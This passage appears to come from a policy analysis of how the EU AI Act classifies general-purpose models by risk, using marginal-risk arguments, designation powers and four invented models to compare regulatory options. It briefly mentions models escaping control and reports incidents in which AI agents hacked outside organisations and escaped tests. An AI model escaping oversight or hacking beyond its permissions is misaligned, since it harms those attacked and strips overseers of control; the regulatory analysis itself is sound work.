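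*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome, in which every model looks incrementally safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most mature safety-critical industries judge acceptable risk against a stable baseline, while AI developers use different ones.

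Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the company can withdraw it, and the baseline then falls again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that developers should not justify open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones, since total risk could then grow exponentially.

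California's exclusion for public information seems to avoid this, because other foundation models do not count as a public source. But if someone posts a model's instructions on a website, the website arguably counts. The exclusion could then apply to the next model that gives the same instructions, even though the information originally came from AI.

Developers can also shift the comparison by rewording their frameworks, and *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks these changes. One threshold for AI research used to apply to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The later version, which Google DeepMind still uses, requires that the model "has been used" in this way. A model that could accelerate development this much but has not yet been used to do so no longer meets the threshold.

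### Added risk and total risk

Supporters of relative measures reply that a rule should address only the risk a model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers that added risk minimal if an open model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It would reserve the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones and apply lighter measures to those well below them. On this view, a strict rule for Kestrel's imitators would burden their developers and users without hindering attackers, who already have Kestrel.

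Williams and colleagues agree that looking at added risk is generally sensible. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total with confidence. But they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. A second unprotected model adds no risk only if attackers already know about the first, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. These conditions may not hold, especially the last, because models have different strengths. The argument for this baseline is even weaker for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

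One principle in European transport regulation also judges safety by comparison, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next. A clause that lets an AI developer match a careless competitor lowers the standard instead. Williams and colleagues note that it would sound odd for an airline to ask to cut its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

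*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, attacks the reply more broadly. It argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's added risk should be about a third to a tenth of the total, which is not low enough to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A commenter disputes the arithmetic with a case of three developers that are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is 99.2%, and without one of the developers it would be 96%, so that developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example makes relative measures look worse, because each developer's contribution seems smallest when the overall situation is most dangerous.

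The reply therefore works better for a single company than for a legislature. A company controls only its own models, so it can reasonably ask what difference its safeguards make. A legislature can bind all the companies, and if it judges each model by what that model adds, it may never act on the danger the models create together. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos at five different mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

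EU practice has not settled the matter. Williams and colleagues read the Code of Practice as letting a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it against theft. They found it less clear whether a company may also use a competitor's model to justify weaker protections against misuse.

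## How named dangers could enter the EU test

The EU could give named dangers a larger role in its test without rewriting the AI Act, because the Act lets the European Commission designate individual models and update the criteria it uses. But most of these powers depend on Article 3(64), which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission could therefore have good evidence that a model is dangerous and still lack clear authority to put it in the stricter class.

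### Designating a single model

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can classify a model by its own decision if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation, money, time or energy used in training. It also lists the model's inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences, and evaluations of what the model can do. The last criteria concern reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

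The annex names no dangerous ability, but the Commission could consider evidence of one. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a practice network is an evaluation of its capabilities. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation, and both matter for loss of control.

The harder question is whether a model counts as "equivalent" if it matches the best models at hacking but is mediocre at everything else. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities without adding "overall", so the Commission could argue that matching the leaders in one dangerous field is enough. The provider could reply that under Recital 111 the tests should predict generality, and that Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could rely on the model's impact instead, but Annex XIII measures impact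 by the number of users, and a hacking model could do a great deal of damage with only 50 users.

Article 52(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, also lets the Commission amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria". The Commission could add, for example, the ability to attack well-defended networks without human help. Providers would then know that evidence of this ability counts. A model would still have to be equivalent to the leading models, because that requirement is in Article 51 and the Commission can't remove it by amending an annex.

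### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act gives a scientific panel part of the job of alerting the Commission to dangerous models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains that the panel should use "qualified alerts" to tell the AI Office about models that may belong in the stricter class.

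According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51. Under Article 52(4), an alert about a concrete risk can start the designation process. This is the closest the classification procedure comes to a hazard-specific trigger, since the panel could act on a named danger without first comparing the model with the frontier. After the alert, however, the Commission would still apply Annex XIII and face the same argument about equivalence.

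### Updating the threshold and the benchmarks

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers in an existing law. The article does not limit the Commission to general benchmarks, and under Recital 111 the tools should predict systemic risk as well as generality. A benchmark for biological or cyber capabilities could therefore qualify.

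Under the same paragraph, the purpose of these updates is for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". A test of whether a model hacks as well as the best models fits that purpose, but a fixed level of danger fits it poorly because it would not change as models improved. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also rejects the idea that high-impact capabilities refer to a fixed level. Delegated acts can only change non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use one to replace the definition in Article 3(64).

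### What a provider can argue

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, Article 52(2) lets it argue that the model exceptionally "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". The guidelines describe two ways to do this. The provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced models, using benchmark results or forecasts and details such as how it curated the training data. Or it can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. Evidence that the model has little dangerous ability would support this second argument.

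The guidelines don't let a provider base such an argument on existing or planned mitigations, because the model still poses risks that someone has to manage. Refusing questions about nerve agents therefore doesn't move a chatbot out of the stricter class, and it wouldn't have done so under Biden's order either.

The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission could later designate the same model. The Commission's reading of the Act does not bind a court, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could also change its reading by revising its guidelines.

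### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July. It did not change the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, or Articles 51 to 55, Article 90 and Annex XIII. It restated the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts and gave the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object to each one. Either can extend that period by three months.

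The Commission does not seem in a hurry to use these powers on named dangers. According to LexisNexis, an internal note from early 2026 gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Work on those criteria could add dangerous capabilities to Annex XIII.

The question has since become more pressing. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the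 Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and can require notification before training ends. A hazard-specific trigger would not settle whether the Act covers escaped test models, because it too would need to apply before a model reaches the market.

The Omnibus added one named danger to another part of the Act. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply even if the system's maker never intended this use, provided that such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. It applies regardless of how much compute the system used or how it compares with the frontier. This shows that the EU can write a rule for a specific hazard, though this one covers AI systems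 and takes providers' safeguards into account.

### Four models to test the options

Four invented models show what each change would do. Kestrel is the model from the earlier example, one year after its release. The best general score is now 165, and the cut-off for matching the most advanced models is 155.

| Model | Training operations | General score | Biological danger | Cyber danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
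| Osprey, a large general model | 2 × 10^26 | 165 | Low | Low |
| Wren, a small model trained on DNA | 3.6 × 10^22 | None | High | None |
| Kestrel, last year's leader | 3 × 10^25 | 150 | High | Moderate |
| Shrike, an efficient general model | 6 × 10^24 | 140 | Low | High, equal to the best |

Osprey's developer removed virology and attack code from the training data. Osprey is probably the least realistic of the four, since a leading model is usually good at programming and therefore at some kinds of hacking.

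The current test covers Osprey by both score and compute. Kestrel now scores below the cut-off but is still above the compute threshold. Its developer can't easily use the lower ranking to argue that Kestrel should no longer be covered, because Article 52(2) ties that argument to the original notification, when Kestrel led the field. The guidelines describe later reassessments only for models that the Commission has designated. If another company notified the Commission today of a new model as capable as Kestrel, it could make the argument immediately.

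Shrike is below both lines, so the test misses it unless the Commission intervenes. Wren probably isn't a general-purpose model at all.

### Adding biological and cyber benchmarks

The Commission could add tests of biological and cyber ability to its measure of high-impact capabilities. Trump's order of June 2026 similarly uses a benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models it covers. With the added tests, the EU measure could cover a model like Shrike, which matches the leading models at hacking but trails them in other subjects.

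The result depends on how the Commission combines the scores. Suppose it takes a plain average of four general benchmarks, one biological test and one cyber test, on the common scale that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. The reference model scores 1.0 on everything, so the cut-off is 1.0. Shrike scores 0.5 on five of the tests and 2.5 on the cyber test:

(5 × 0.5 + 2.5) / 6 = 0.83

Osprey scores 1.6 on the general benchmarks and −0.5 on the two tests of dangerous ability:

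(4 × 1.6 − 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.90

Both miss the cut-off. The average would still leave out the model skilled at hacking, and it would give Osprey's developer a new argument against the compute presumption. For this option to work, the Commission would have to score each danger separately and cover any model that matches the leading models on at least one.

The regulator could also consider danger less directly, through the choice of reference model in the capability measure. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator make this choice on legal, policy and risk grounds. If models slightly behind the leaders could do serious harm, the regulator could pick a weaker reference model to cover them too. But this would also cover harmless models with the same general score.

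The best objection is that good tests of dangerous ability don't suit this kind of measure. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public, cheap benchmarks, but a serious cyber test is expensive and works best if it stays secret. Biology question sets are cheap, but once many ordinary models match the leaders' top marks, a separate biology score would cover far more models than the AI Office could supervise.

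A delegated act could add the benchmarks, so this option would not need new legislation. Separate scoring is legally riskier than an average, since a provider whose model qualified only because of its hacking ability could argue in court that the Commission had changed the definition itself.

### Designating models on evidence of danger

The Commission could also leave the general measure unchanged and designate dangerous models one at a time, even if they took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. This borrows from section 3(k) of Biden's order, which defined models by what they could help someone do. It would suit Shrike well, because the Commission could point to a cyber test on which Shrike equals the best models and argue that this makes its capabilities equivalent to theirs.

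It would work less well for a cheap new model with Kestrel's biological ability. That model might be able to help a novice make a pathogen, but the leading models would be better at it by now, so calling the new one "equivalent" would be hard to defend. A fixed danger threshold that applies regardless of what the leading models can do would probably require amending Article 51. The Commission could start with models like Shrike under the present text, preferably after adding the dangerous abilities to Annex XIII to warn companies.

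If a company made Shrike by distilling its own frontier model, the current EU rules might cover it. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops downstream of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as one reason for defining the lifecycle broadly. They don't settle whether a smaller model trained from scratch on a larger one's outputs counts as the same model. If it does, the EU rules would close a gap that the American state laws leave open.

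The main problem with designation is that it may come too late. Providers don't have to notify the Commission about models below the compute threshold, so the panel or the AI Office has to find the danger first. The AI Office can ask most providers for technical documentation, but open-source models are generally exempt unless they are already in the stricter class. The provider's extra duties would start only when the Commission told it about the designation. By then, people could have copied an open-weight Shrike all over the world. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* similarly calls for early notice of open-source models because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

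The Commission could reduce this delay by asking providers of models just below the threshold for test results on a few named dangers. Making that a general duty would be difficult without new legislation, since the Act requires evaluations only for models already in the stricter class.

### Letting providers prove low danger

The EU could also use evidence about named dangers to exclude models. This idea draws on Anthropic's requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough below each threshold, and on the exclusion for low-risk models in the July 2025 draft of California's SB 53.

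Under this option, Osprey's developer could present the results of biological and cyber tests and ask for the model to leave the stricter class. That would reward developers for removing dangerous knowledge from their models. The option would not help Kestrel's developer, because that model's biological ability is high, and it would not add Shrike or Wren to the class.

Article 52(2) seems to allow such an argument, so the Commission could accept it by revising its guidelines. It would have to decide whether filtered training data is one of a model's "specific characteristics" or a mitigation, which doesn't count. The guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, which supports the provider. But the EU's explanation of the ban on intimate images lists "data cleaning" as a safeguard, alongside training a model to refuse. It would be more sensible to distinguish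 a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but won't use it. A provider claiming that its model lacks an ability should still have to show that nobody could easily restore it with further training.

The strongest objection is that a few good test results can't show that a model poses no systemic risk. Article 3(65) also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and Osprey might be extremely good at manipulating voters. As one of the best models in the world, it is also among the most likely to have abilities that nobody has thought to test. If Osprey left the stricter class, its developer would no longer have a legal duty to look for them. It would be safer to use the same evidence to reduce the developer's duties than to remove them.

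### Scaling duties by hazard

The EU could keep its general test for coverage and use named dangers to set how much each provider must do. This is close to the SAFE AI Act's plan for a common government scale of hazards. Osprey's developer would still have to look for unexpected dangers and report incidents, but it could skip the most expensive biological safeguards. Kestrel's developer would need strong protection against misuse and theft.

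The Code of Practice already works partly this way, since companies set risk tiers and plan safeguards for each. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects measures to be proportionate to the systemic risks. The main change would be that officials, not companies, set the tiers. The tiers could also stay fixed as the most advanced models improved, because they would not have to fit the comparison in Article 3(64).

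The AI Office could use a revised Code to encourage companies to adopt common hazard levels, but the Code is voluntary. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to set binding common rules if a code is unfinished or inadequate, but the Commission has already assessed the current Code as adequate. Unless that assessment changes, binding hazard levels would probably need new legislation.

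This option's most serious weakness is that it does nothing about dangerous models that the general test misses. Shrike's developer, for example, would have no duties to scale. The option would therefore work well with designation, which would bring Shrike under the rules, while the common levels would determine which cyber safeguards its developer needed.

### The results side by side

The table is based on the assumptions that the Commission scores each danger separately when it adds benchmarks, and that the courts accept that matching the leading models in one dangerous field is enough to meet the test.

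| | Current test | Added benchmarks | Designation on danger | Proof of low danger | Duties scaled by hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Covered | Covered | Covered | Could leave | Covered, with lighter duties |
| Wren | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Kestrel | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, with strict biological safeguards |
| Shrike | Not covered | Covered | Covered once designated | Not covered | Not covered |
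| New legislation? | No | Probably not | Not for Shrike | Probably not | Yes, for binding levels |

None of the options covers Wren, because they all apply only to general-purpose models. Wren probably isn't one, since it is below the 10^23 criterion in the Commission's guidelines and can't generate language, images or video.

This limits the usefulness of Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences. The reference could help the Commission designate a chatbot that can also read and write DNA, but the annex applies only after a model has qualified as general-purpose.

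To cover Wren, the EU would need a separate category for specialised biological models, defined by the type of training data or by what the model can design. Such an amendment need not take many years. The EU's data-protection bodies gave their opinion on the Omnibus in January 2026, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in July. This rule would be harder to write than the ban on intimate images, because anyone can recognise a banned image, but finding out whether a new protein is dangerous may require laboratory tests.
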